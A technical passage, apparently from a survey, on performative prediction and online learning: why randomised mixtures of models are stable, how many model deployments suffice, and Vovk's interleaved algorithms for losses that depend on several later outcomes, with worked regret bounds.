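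Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the result on stability to reactions that also change the data. They run any algorithm whose average ordinary regret goes to zero, then choose at random among the models it produced. This mixture is stable to within the average regret, apart from sampling error, however people react. Randomising is necessary in general because there may be no single stable prediction. Suppose, much as in Dawid's example, that the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most $1/2$ and 0 otherwise. No single prediction is then stable, and a company that always retrains its model on the latest outcomes would predict $0, 1, 0, 1, \ldots$. Such an abrupt change at a cutoff is realistic, since schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level.

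Putting each new model into use takes time and money. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that for a convex loss and models with $d$ parameters, about $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ models are enough for a mixture that is stable to within $\epsilon$. With ten parameters and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 46 models, compared with 10,000 for an algorithm whose average regret is $1/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the loss is also strongly convex and smooth, and people react weakly enough to the predictions, averaging the parameters of these models gives a single stable model.

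### Losses that depend on later outcomes

Vovk names a second limitation of his results, which also applies to small decision makers. In his game, each round's loss depends only on the next outcome. But a shop that orders stock for two days has a loss of the form $\lambda(x_n, \gamma_n, y_n, y_{n+1})$, and when it orders again on Tuesday, it does not yet know the loss from Monday's order.

His solution is to run two prediction algorithms, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. Each treats the pair $(y_n, y_{n+1})$ as a single outcome. The algorithm for odd rounds makes a prediction in round 1 and learns its loss after round 2, in time for round 3. If the loss depends on $k$ outcomes, Predictor needs $k$ algorithms.

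Each algorithm learns from only one round in $k$. If its regret over $N$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{N}$, the total regret of all $k$ algorithms is at most

$$k \cdot C\sqrt{N/k} = C\sqrt{kN},$$

so it takes $k$ times as many rounds to reach the same bound on average regret. In a blog post, *On-line learning of regular decision rules*, Vovk gives a bound for absolute loss that comes to $3\sqrt{N}$ against the rule $D(x) = x$. The average falls to 0.1 after 900 rounds. With the same constant and a loss that depends on seven outcomes, it would take 6,300. For losses that allow a regret bound independent of $N$, the bound becomes $k$ times as large. Vovk considers the method a stopgap and calls for "cleaner and more principled approaches".

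The method also has a problem with losses that require randomising. Suppose the loss is 1 if $\gamma_n$ differs from $y_{n+1}$, and 0 otherwise. Reality sees the prediction drawn in round $n$ before announcing $y_{n+1}$, so it can always announce the other bit, as in Cover's example. Randomising therefore no longer helps. With a convex loss, Predictor does not need to randomise, and the interleaved algorithms remain universally consistent.
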